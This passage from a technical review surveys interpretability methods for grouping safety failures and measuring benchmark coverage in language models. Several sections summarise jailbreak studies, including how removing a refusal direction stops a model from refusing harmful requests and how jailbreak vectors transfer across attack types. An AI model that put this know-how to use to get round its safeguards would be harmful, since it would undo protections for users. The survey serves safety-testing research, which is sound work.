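They ran QDG on 10,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, using the smallest Pythia model then available. It has 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They left out the gradients of these conversion weights, partly because those gradients might reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. Computing the similarities took a few hours on one high-end graphics processor.

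With 400 clusters, many of the groups made sense. In one, the model predicted different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence. But within most clusters, the model always predicted the same token. Michaud and colleagues read through these and found that the reason for the prediction was usually the same too. They got similar results with a model with 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. One of its clusters contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve picking the right noun from earlier in the story.

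They also tried QDG on a toy network whose subtasks they had designed. Items from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, which supports the basic idea. But the cluster sizes did not match the subtask frequencies, so a cluster's size may not be a reliable measure of how common a failure is.

QDG puts each prediction in one cluster, which assumes that each prediction relies on only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues think this assumption is probably unrealistic, and they call the method "neither very principled nor scalable".

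### A circuit for each cluster

QDG groups predictions but doesn't explain how the model makes them. Marks and colleagues, including Michaud, added that explanation. They used the same small model, called Pythia-70M when all its weights are counted, to cluster texts from the Pile by raw activations, SAE features, gradients or attributions. To cluster 100,000 texts by gradient, they multiplied each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compressed it to 30,000 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.

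For each cluster, they then built a circuit, which consists of the internal components that matter most for the cluster's predictions and the connections between them. The components were SAE features, so a person could tell what each one responded to. The whole process needed almost no human help and produced thousands of circuits.

The circuits showed that some clusters combined different mechanisms, though anyone reading only the texts would probably have described each cluster as one behaviour with one cause. In cluster 475, Pythia-70M predicted "to" before a verb. One set of features responded to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another responded to an object before "to", as in "They asked us to". In cluster 382, the model continued a sequence. Some features did this for numbers in general, while others detected a narrow pattern, such as a letter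 that had earlier been followed by a 3, and predicted 3 when the letter appeared again.

Suppose some prompts in a cluster fail because of one mechanism and the rest because of another. If a developer repairs only the first mechanism, the failure rate falls, but the developer may mistake the remaining failures for noise.

Marks and colleagues chose these two clusters as examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common mixtures are. They say that evaluating the clusters and circuits is an important open problem.

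A circuit can also fail to reveal that a dataset mixes tasks the model handles differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined two such tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserved when they disabled everything else, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. Each task's circuit did poorly on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scoring 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit built from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher who saw only those last two scores could easily conclude that the model had one mechanism for both tasks.

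### Larger models

Rai and colleagues went on to cluster examples by attribution in models of up to 8 billion weights. For each example, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed, which gave about a million numbers per example for Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded only which connections mattered, compressed this record to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions along which the data vary most), and ran k-means. Then they built a circuit for each cluster.

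When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. The results were weaker for variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked for the other, the best sign that the model handles them differently. The clustering separated the variants in all seven, and in four of them the clusters' circuits also divided cleanly, each covering a different variant. Random splits of the data gave a boundary between the variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splits.

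Safety prompts probably resemble the variants more than the separate tasks. Two fraud requests that differ only in framing, for example, are variants of one task, and the tester wants to know whether the model processes them differently. The method seems able to detect large differences in mechanism but could easily miss subtle ones. Rai and colleagues also gave k-means the correct number of variants, which a safety tester would not know.

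Gradient methods now also work on larger models, and on whole responses instead of single tokens. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) ran maths solutions written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, through a third model with 1.5 billion weights. They computed a gradient for each complete solution, compressed it with a random projection and clustered the results. The clusters identified which model had written each solution with an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and misses) of 98.7%. But the third model only processed solutions it had not written, and the two models that wrote them have distinct styles, so a simple comparison of word choice might have separated the solutions as well.

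Rosser applied a related method to Gemma-3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights, by fine-tuning the model through a small add-on of 2.2 million weights and computing gradients only for the add-on. Rosser took 5,000 examples of instructions and responses, compressed each gradient to 6,800 numbers, and broke the gradients down into 500 "atoms", which are directions that many examples share. As with a small SAE, one example can belong to several atoms.

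The clearest atoms followed the type of task, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar, and cut across subjects like science and history. This suggests that the method could find groups that a list of topics would miss. Two atoms captured responses in which the model asks for missing input ("Please provide the input"). Rosser labels this behaviour "refusal", although it has nothing to do with safety. When Rosser changed the model's weights along one of these atoms, the share of test questions that got such a response fell from 50% to 0%, and the model replied "Okay." instead. This shows that the atom's direction affects the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a plausible label.

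Most of the atoms were much less useful. Rosser measured how similar the gradients of each atom's top examples were, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, and only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how many atoms each example may use. At a tenth of the chosen value, a typical atom covered about half the dataset, and at ten times the value, no atoms were usable.

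### Adapting the method to failures

All of these experiments grouped ordinary text, reasoning or training data, and none confirmed a new safety failure. Testers would have to make a few changes to use the methods on failures.

For QDG, Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability of more than about 90%. They reasoned that a model that gets a prediction wrong may have no mechanism for getting it right, so there would be nothing to group. But a model that helps with a harmful request presumably gave a low probability to the correct response, a refusal, so this filter would remove the prompts the tester cares about.

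The tester could instead compute the gradient on the model's actual response. Models usually find their own responses fairly likely, harmful or not, so the failures would stay in. But QDG tends to group predictions of the same token, and refusals often start with the same few words. The tester might get one cluster of refusals and one of everything else, a split already known from the judgements. Clustering only the failures would avoid this, but there may not be many. A model that fails on 3% of AILuminate's 12,000 prompts has 360 failures, fewer than the number of clusters in the original experiment.

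Another option is to measure the same output for every prompt, for example

$$m=\log P(\text{“I can’t”})-\log P(\text{“Sure”})$$

where each probability is for the start of the response. Attributions for $m$ estimate what pushed the model towards refusing or away from it, regardless of what it went on to write. This would suit the story-framing example. It would do little for responses that open with a refusal and then help anyway, or for failures that have nothing to do with refusing, such as confident but dangerous medical advice.

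QDG also leaves out tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, because these are very common and the method had trouble clustering them. Some jailbreaks ask the model to repeat, complete or translate harmful text already in the prompt, and these may well rely on copying. A safety tester would probably have to restore those cases and accept messier clusters.

Using raw activations avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require a correct answer or a chosen output. A tester can record the activations before the model responds and add the judgements later. But the clusters may reflect information about the prompt that the model encoded and never used.

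## Do groups formed from internals differ from groups formed by meaning or type of harm?

Groups formed from a model's internals often differ from groups formed by meaning, at least for ordinary questions and simple test tasks. It is less clear whether they differ from harm categories. Most researchers who have studied how models represent harmful prompts sorted the prompts by category first and then measured how similar the categories looked inside the model. This method can show that two categories overlap, but it can't find a group made up of some prompts from each of several categories.

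### Sorting answers by meaning and by mechanism

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) made the most direct comparison between internals and meaning in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They sampled many answers to the same question from one model and described each answer both by its meaning and by the internal features that pushed the model towards it.

A semantic embedding from a separate model represents the meaning. For the mechanism, they use transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder imitates one of the model's feed-forward steps using only a few active features at a time. A feature's attribution to one token of the answer is again its activity times a derivative. Averaging over the answer's $T$ tokens gives one number for each feature $j$, and these numbers make up the attribution vector $a$:

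$$a[j] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_j \, \frac{\partial \tilde\ell_{y_t}}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $h_j$ is the feature's activity, and $\tilde\ell_{y_t}$ is the logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) of the answer's $t$-th token minus the average logit of all tokens.

Suppose a feature has an activity of 2, and its derivatives for a three-token answer are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The attributions are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, which average 0.2, so the feature pushed slightly towards this answer.

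All these features come from the question, so the vector leaves out how the answer's early words influenced its later ones. This probably matters little here, because the answers had at most 20 tokens. But Cho and colleagues found that, in a smaller model, the answer's earlier words mattered about as much as the question by around the 25th token. Harmful responses often run to hundreds of tokens, so the vector would miss much of what influenced them.

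The clustering algorithm then tries to minimise

$$H(C) + \beta_e D_e + \beta_a D_a$$

$D_e$ is the average squared distance between an answer's embedding and the centre of its cluster. $D_a$ is the corresponding average for attribution vectors, using absolute distance instead of squared. $H(C)$ is the entropy of the clustering,

$$H(C) = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

where $P_k$ is cluster $k$'s share of the answers, with likelier answers counting for more. The entropy is 0 for a single cluster and 0.69 for two equal ones, so it works as a charge for having more clusters. The algorithm starts with one cluster and splits it whenever the fall in distance is worth more than the rise in entropy. The analyst doesn't choose the number of clusters directly, but larger values of $\beta_e$ and $\beta_a$ produce more of them.

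This penalty makes rare groups harder to find. Splitting a single cluster in half adds a penalty of 0.69. Splitting off 3% of the answers adds 0.13, which is about a fifth as much for a new cluster only a seventeenth as large as one of the halves. A rare group therefore has to be more distinct than a common one to get its own cluster, which is a drawback if the rare group is the failure a tester wants to find.

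### Did the two views disagree?

Cho and colleagues sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, to each of 300 questions from AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one valid reading. They also ran k-means on the embeddings alone and on the attributions alone. A clustering that looked clean by one measure could look poor by the other. In one example, two answers with the same meaning had different attributions, while two with different meanings had similar attributions.

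These are some of the results for different methods, with lower distances meaning tighter clusters:

| Method | Entropy | Embedding distance | Attribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint clustering, equal weights | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 |
| K-means on embeddings | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 |
| K-means on attributions | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 |
| Joint clustering, nearly everything in one cluster | 0.00 | 0.26 | 18.85 |

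In the two k-means rows, clusters made from embeddings are about 40% looser in attribution distance than clusters made from attributions, and the reverse is true for embedding distance. So grouping answers by meaning is a poor substitute for grouping them by mechanism, at least on this dataset.

The evidence that joint clustering is better than k-means is much weaker. The joint method had the lowest combined distance in 94% of settings, but this distance is part of the objective that the method minimises. With equal weights, meaning contributes only about 2% of the combined distance, because the attribution distances are much larger than the embedding distances. The joint clusters in the table are no tighter in meaning than those made from attributions alone.

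The last row suggests a bigger problem. With nearly all the answers in a single cluster, the attribution distance was 18.85, lower than k-means achieved with any number of clusters that Cho and colleagues list. Dividing a cluster can't increase this distance if the centres are chosen optimally each time. The result is probably because the joint method used medians as centres, which suit absolute distance, while k-means used averages, which don't. If so, much of the 94% comes from the choice of centre and is little evidence of which answers belong together.

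### Does the mechanism matter to the model?

The steering test is better evidence. For each cluster, Cho and colleagues took the most central answer and picked the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions. They scaled the activity of these features from zero to double, and reversed the change for features that pushed against the answer. If the answers in a cluster share a mechanism, turning it up should raise the other answers' logits and turning it down should lower them.

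For the joint clusters, the rank correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was 0.20 to 0.35, depending on the settings. For clusters based on embeddings alone, it was roughly zero (−0.13 to 0.05). Steering with a random answer from each joint cluster, instead of the central one, gave a correlation of 0.10 to 0.22.

This supports the idea that answers with similar meanings can depend on different features. But an attribution is already an estimate of how scaling a feature would change a logit, so scaling the features shared by answers with similar attributions should affect those answers in a similar way, almost by construction. The test confirms that the estimates are accurate enough to be useful, which wasn't guaranteed, but the correlations are modest. Cho and colleagues also measured logit changes for answers they had already collected, so these changes don't show that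 the model would have given different answers.

In one example, the model was asked who sang "If God Was One of Us" and named Gloria Gaynor, the Highwaymen and Dusty Springfield, among many others (it was Joan Osborne). With the weights set low, the algorithm found three clusters of answers: solo artists with the song title in bold, solo artists without the bold title, and bands with a longer description. The names varied widely within each cluster. The clusters mostly followed formatting and style, so a tester looking for false answers would have found them in all three. Higher weights gave five and then nine clusters, which separated, for example, answers that list a band's members from answers that describe its genre.

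The study used ordinary questions instead of safety prompts. It analysed the target model's own internals but didn't try to confirm a new failure. It also grouped answers to a single question, so the method would need to change before it could group the prompts in a safety dataset. Each number in an attribution vector belongs to a feature at a particular position in the question, such as the fifth token. The fifth token of another prompt is a different word, so the vectors for two prompts can't be compared number by number. A tester could add up each feature's attributions over all positions, but this would lose information about which words mattered.

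### Different circuits for the same task

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) compared different prompts for a standard test task in which a model has to work out who receives something. For example, the right continuation of "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" is "Anna". They wrote 3,000 prompts from 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order at the start, and gave them to GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

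For every prompt that a model answered correctly, they traced the signals that its attention heads relied on. This gave one circuit per prompt. They compared circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 0 if two circuits have the same parts and 1 if they have none in common:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Then they clustered the prompts by these distances. None of the models had a single circuit for all the prompts, even though the task was always the same. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts split by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, they split by sentence template, and the order of the names hardly mattered. In Gemma-2 2B, they showed only a weak tendency to split by either.

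The groups also depended on how much detail Franco and colleagues included when describing the circuits. Lists of components, or of the connections between them, gave fairly blurred groups. The groups were sharpest when the descriptions also included which signal passed along each connection. A safety tester who used a coarser description could easily conclude that the prompts had no groups.

Differences between models may matter more for safety testing than differences between prompts. If two small models of similar design group the same prompts differently, clusters from one model may not describe how another processes the same test set.

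The clusters were not very surprising, because in two of the three models they followed properties of the text that a person could have labelled in advance. The internals added information about which of these properties mattered for each model. Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, so they could not have found a failure.

Two circuits may have few parts in common and still do the same job. In most pairs of task variants that Rai and colleagues compared, at least one variant's circuit also worked for the other. They used other models and a different way of building circuits, so the two results don't contradict each other.

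### Do harm categories share a direction?

Neither of these studies used harmful prompts. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, did, and they compared the internals with human categories directly. They took 55 subcategories of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, from an existing dataset. For each one, they trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies an activation vector $x$ by learned weights $w_k$ and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

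$$f_k(x) = \sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

The weights $w_k$ form a direction in the model's activations, and a text scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones. On held-out data from the same sources, the probes were about 90% accurate.

Shah and colleagues then asked how many separate directions the 55 probes had really found. They used singular value decomposition, which finds a direction that accounts for as much of the 55 vectors as possible, then another that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If $\sigma_i$ is the size of the $i$-th component, the number needed to account for 95% of the total is

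$$K=\min\left\{m:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{55}\sigma_i^2}\ge 0.95\right\}$$

$K$ was 1 in every layer except one. For vectors of equal length, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between a typical pair, so the probes for scams, weapons and hate were almost identical.

They also ran k-means on the 55 directions and compared the clusters with the dataset's own broader groups of subcategories. The adjusted Rand index averaged 0.0003 across the layers, no better than chance, and never exceeded 0.072.

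The near-zero index could mean that the model organises harm differently from people, but k-means may instead have sorted noise, which would give the same result. If the 55 directions are nearly identical, k-means has only small differences to work with, and each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts. Training the probes again on new prompts would help to settle this, because only real clusters would reappear.

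The shared direction may also be less meaningful than it seems, because all 55 probes used harmless prompts from the same collection of ordinary instructions. Any other difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as style or phrasing, would affect every probe and make the directions look alike. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on prompts from other datasets, the average accuracy was only 65%.

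The direction affects what the model does. Adjusting Llama's activations along it almost eliminated harmful responses on one jailbreak benchmark, with a small loss of general ability. It also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the same attack succeeded every time with or without a similar adjustment.

### Probes can pick up wording

Some mistakes suggest that the probes partly detect words associated with harm. One probe scored the word "weapons" 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening "kitchen knives and other cooking weapons". Another scored "illegal" 0.88 in a sentence about a documentary on Prohibition. A warning about thunderstorms also scored highly because of the word "threat".

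Olmo 3 7B's saved checkpoints include the random weights it started from. Even with those weights, directions for seven harm categories separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. An untrained model has learned nothing about harm, so these directions must depend on differences in the prompts' wording or style. Rewording the test prompts without changing their meaning sharply reduces performance at early checkpoints for some categories. For violence and privacy, performance stays close to perfect, probably because the rewording left other clues in place.

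The relations between the categories also partly exist before training. In the trained model, the directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, nonviolent crime and violence are close together, while privacy is far from the rest. Some of this arrangement is already visible when the weights are random, so it may not reflect how the model understands harm, even though it looks sensible. Most of the reorganisation happens fairly early in training, and the seven categories never merge into one direction.

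Whether harm categories share a direction depends a lot on how researchers extract the directions. The probes in Llama pointed in almost the same direction, while the categories in Olmo overlapped but stayed distinct. I would not draw strong conclusions from either result without controls for wording, which take a lot of work because someone has to write matched prompts.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares requests that a model refuses because it lacks the knowledge with requests it refuses for safety. Its 213 matched sets also include ordinary control prompts. In every layer, the two control prompts were more alike than the two refused ones, so a shared template can't explain what the refusals have in common.

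### Different directions, similar behaviour

Researchers can also compare categories by how the model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of request that a model might decline. Some covered harmful requests, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered requests that were impossible for the model to carry out or too vague to answer, and one covered harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each category, they averaged the activations on 32 prompts from that category and subtracted the average for 32 prompts that the model should answer.

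In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, far lower than among the probes in Llama. When Joad and colleagues clustered the directions, the safety categories mostly grouped together, as did those for impossible and vague requests. At this broad level, the internal groups roughly matched the human ones.

The directions had surprisingly similar effects, though. Adding any of them to the model's activations made it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and refusal rates were similar whichever direction was added. The style of refusal differed, for example in whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. This may be because many of the SAE features active during refusals were shared by several categories, while others were specific to one.

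Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of impossible or vague requests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found similar selectivity in the same model. The directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself had a cosine similarity of only 0.25, and removing either one mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

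These results suggest that a model handles safety refusals differently from other refusals. They are much weaker evidence that it uses separate mechanisms for fraud, hate and weapons, the level of detail most harm taxonomies use. Averaging also hides any variation within a category. If five of the 32 crime prompts triggered an unusual mechanism, they would shift the average only slightly and nobody would notice them.

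### Do different jailbreaks look alike inside a model?

Internal clusters could also follow the type of attack instead of the type of harm. In an early study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) collected 24 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They measured how each jailbreak changed the activations of Vicuna 13B, a chat model now several generations old, compared with the plain request.

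When Ball and colleagues plotted these changes in two dimensions, prompts with the same type of jailbreak appeared close together, and related types were next to each other. They point out that a person sorting the jailbreaks by meaning would have arranged them in much the same way. This is to be expected, because prompts that use the same jailbreak share a lot of text.

They then averaged the changes for each type to get a jailbreak vector. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations often stopped other types too. They tried each vector on 20 successful prompts of each type, and in many cases none of the 20 still worked. With a random vector of the same length, 40% to 100% still worked. Jailbreaks that form separate clusters may therefore rely on something in common, and a developer who treated each cluster as a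 separate failure mode might fix the same problem several times.

More recent results are less clear-cut. *TERM* (2026) plotted several families of jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found them spread over different regions that overlapped with harmless prompts. The plots used t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so they are weak evidence about how far apart the families are. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the concepts involved may vary greatly even from one jailbreak prompt to the next.

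Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, used attributions instead of activations. They built one graph of the features that influenced Llama-2-7B's response to an attack and another for a harmless prompt, then measured how the graphs differed. Of four measures, only the amount of change in the strongest paths through the graph was clearly related to whether the attack succeeded, with a correlation of 0.46.

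That result is based on 30 attacks, four of which succeeded, and the plausible range for the correlation is 0.19 to 0.72. In some pairs, the harmless prompt and the attack were about different subjects, which must account for part of the difference between the graphs. When Wagle and colleagues disabled the top three features in each of the four successful attacks, all four still worked, so those features were evidently not enough to explain the failures.

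All of these jailbreak studies used safety prompts and read the target model's own activations. But the researchers knew the types of attack before they looked at the activations, and none of them confirmed a failure of a type they hadn't already listed.

### Detecting unsafe prompts without naming a failure

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) clustered only safe examples and flagged anything that didn't fit, so their method doesn't start from a list of harms. They had about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models, and recorded SAE features at the last token of the model's own response.

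In the simpler version of the method, k-means sorts the safe examples into clusters, and the method keeps only the $k$ features that are active most often. A new example gets a score based on its distance from the nearest cluster centre $\mu$, counting only those features:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} |z_j(x) - \mu_j|$$

The method flags an example as unsafe if its score is above a threshold. A more elaborate version adapts the SAE to each cluster and measures how badly the adapted SAE reconstructs the activations.

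Chen and colleagues tested both versions on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the five larger models, the two versions scored between 0.86 and 0.94, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe examples, the unsupervised versions caught between 26% and 72% of the unsafe ones, depending on the model.

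The clusters may contribute little to the performance. A standard method that measures distance from the average of all the safe examples, without clusters, had a mean AUROC of 0.893 on the larger models, compared with 0.904 and 0.909 for the two clustering versions. Most of the signal seems to come from unsafe examples having unusual internal representations, however one measures this.

Harmless text can look unusual too. When the test included two kinds of harmless data that were absent from the safe examples, the simpler version's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the models it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The corrected method therefore needs a small amount of labelled data, including examples of unsafe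 text.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not identify a failure mode, because a flag shows only that an example differs from the safe ones. The model may well have refused the flagged request, which would not be a failure. If it helped, the score doesn't show whether the cause was the subject, the wording or something else.

The adjustment worked because the unsafe examples were concentrated in a few of the safe clusters, and the new harmless examples in a few others. Chen and colleagues used this concentration only to correct the scores, but a tester could also read the unsafe examples in one of those clusters, check which ones the model had answered, and write new prompts to test whatever they had in common.

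## Can internal features show what a benchmark fails to test?

The methods described so far sort prompts that a tester already has. Coverage testing measures how much of a model's internal space those prompts use, to find what they leave out. If no prompt activates some part of the model, a failure that depends on that part could go unnoticed. The score is based on activations, not the model's responses, so a gap only suggests where to write new prompts.

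### Neuron coverage in small networks

The idea comes from ordinary software testing. Programmers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, because a line that never runs could contain any bug. This works badly for a neural network, which runs mostly the same lines of code for every input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues therefore counted neurons instead. A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its activation is one number. The neuron coverage of a test set $D$ is the share of the network's $N$ neurons whose activation $a_n$ goes above a threshold $t$ for at least one input:

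$$\text{NC}(D)=\frac{\left|\{n:\ a_n(x)>t \text{ for some } x\in D\}\right|}{N}$$

A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so even a large test set could apparently leave much of a network unused.

Researchers soon proposed stricter versions, several of which appear in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). One splits each neuron's range of values on the training data into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the test set reaches. Another counts the neurons whose values on the test set go above that range.

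It was less clear that higher coverage meant better tests. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) points out that 25 random inputs can activate nearly every neuron, and that networks still misbehave in unusual cases even then. The result probably differs from the one for the digits because the networks and thresholds were different, which also makes it hard for a tester to know whether 80% is good. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. This is likely in part because a neuron takes part in many different computations, so activating it once tests very little.

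### Neuron coverage in language models

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which of these measures could work on a much larger model. They ruled out any that need each neuron's range over the training data, because storing the activations for 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of that data, took 5.2 terabytes.

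They also clustered the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat on 800 queries, split equally among ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests, and harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an algorithm had optimised to get around the model's training. At an early layer, the two harmful groups fell into one cluster. By the last layer they had split into separate clusters, while the ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. Neuron activations also distinguished normal queries from jailbreaks with 93.61% accuracy on average. This study used safety prompts and read activations from the target model itself, but the attacks were of known types, and the suffixes alone could account for much of the separation.

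A language model also computes new activations for every token it writes, so a tester has to decide when a neuron counts as covered. *LeCov* (2024) gives two criteria. One counts a neuron if it was active at any step of the response, and the other counts it only if it was active more than a set number of times.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether coverage reveals errors. They altered inputs for tasks such as sorting news articles and judging the sentiment of reviews. Some alterations made the model give a wrong answer and others made no difference. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless alterations. Coverage was better at measuring variety. It tracked how spread out the inputs were in 26 of 33 set-ups, and how evenly they covered the tasks' categories in 30 of 33. These were not safety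 prompts, and most of the models, such as BERT and GPT-2, are old and small. But the result suggests that neuron coverage mostly detects new kinds of input. This is a problem for safety testing, because adding a cake recipe to a set of bomb-making requests could raise coverage without testing safety any further.

### From neurons to features

SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons because they usually have labels. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team behind the Qwen models describes a benchmark by its footprint, the set of all the features that its items activate:

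$$F(D)=\bigcup_{x\in D}\{c:\ z_c(x)>0\}$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the activity of feature $c$ at the last token of item $x$. The team gives the example of two maths problems, one about the percentage of spools that are blue and the other about the percentage of socks that are red. Both need the same calculation, so the second should add little to the footprint. A benchmark with many such pairs is larger than it needs to be.

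*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a method for finding two kinds of gap. A benchmark gap is a feature that the test items rarely activate. A model gap is a feature that tends to be active when the model does badly.

They start by averaging a feature's activity over the $T_i$ tokens of item $i$, so that long items don't count for more than short ones:

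$$s_{c,i}=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i} z_c(x_{i,j})$$

The coverage of feature $c$ in benchmark $b$ is its total activity divided by the average total for all $K$ features:

$$\text{coverage}(b,c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in b}s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i\in b}s_{c',i}}$$

A coverage of 1 means that the feature is as active on the benchmark as the average feature. Bohacek and colleagues average coverage over all the benchmarks and count a feature as missing if the result is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. For example, if the average feature has a total activity of 200 in every benchmark and a refusal feature has a total of 1 in each, the refusal feature's coverage is 0.005, so it counts as missing even though it was slightly active.

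For model gaps, they weight the model's score on each item, $m_i$, by how active the feature was:

$$\text{performance}(b,c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in b}m_i\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_{i\in b}s_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a feature has an activity of 3 on a question the model gets wrong and 1 on a question it gets right. Its performance is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25. A feature is a model gap if its average performance over the benchmarks in which it is active is below the same small threshold.

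That threshold is very strict for common features and very loose for rare ones. In the earlier example, the model failed on 40 of the 50 fraud prompts that asked for a table. A feature active equally on those 50 prompts and nowhere else would have a performance of 0.2, so it would rank near the bottom but would not count as a gap. A feature active on a single question that the model got wrong would have a performance of 0 and would count. This may help explain why the method found more than 8,000 gaps in one model. For three of the other models, Bohacek and colleagues sensibly took their examples only from features that were active in at least five benchmarks and 50 items.

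### The gaps they found

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks: two each on factual accuracy, maths and social bias, and four on reasoning. The SAE, from Goodfire, has about 65,000 features. Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

A few features had very high coverage, including one for discussions of English football, while 314 others were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many of the missing or least-covered features concerned the assistant's own behaviour, such as explaining its limitations or asking for more information. One was labelled "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay".

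The worst-performing features also included some related to safety, such as "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". The best-performing features included "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Bohacek and colleagues interpret this contrast as a bias towards sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement), which earlier research had documented.

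That interpretation goes well beyond the evidence. None of the ten benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so anyone reading the list would expect low coverage of refusal. A low performance score for the refusal feature means that the model tended to get questions about things like arithmetic, logic and stereotypes wrong when the feature was active. It doesn't show that the model fails to refuse. Similarly, high accuracy when a "commitment to help" feature is active is not evidence of flattery.

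The low coverage may also depend on which text they analysed. Their method, as defined, uses the text of each test item, but features about what the assistant says are probably most active in the assistant's responses. For conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, they included the responses too, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered. That is better evidence of a gap, though it may only reflect what people ask for on Chatbot Arena.

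Some gaps outside safety were easier to check. Measured with Qwen3-4B's features, SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, had low coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the features for "Cuba" and invasions were almost never active together. Bohacek and colleagues took this as a hint that the Cuban missile crisis was missing, and a keyword search and manual review found no question about it.

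These checks show that low coverage can mean the content really is absent from a benchmark. The MMLU example also needed a lot of human judgement, because the model has at least 159,000 features, which form more than 12 billion pairs. Most of those pairs presumably never occur in MMLU, and nearly all of them would be useless as exam topics.

### Did the model gaps correspond to real failures?

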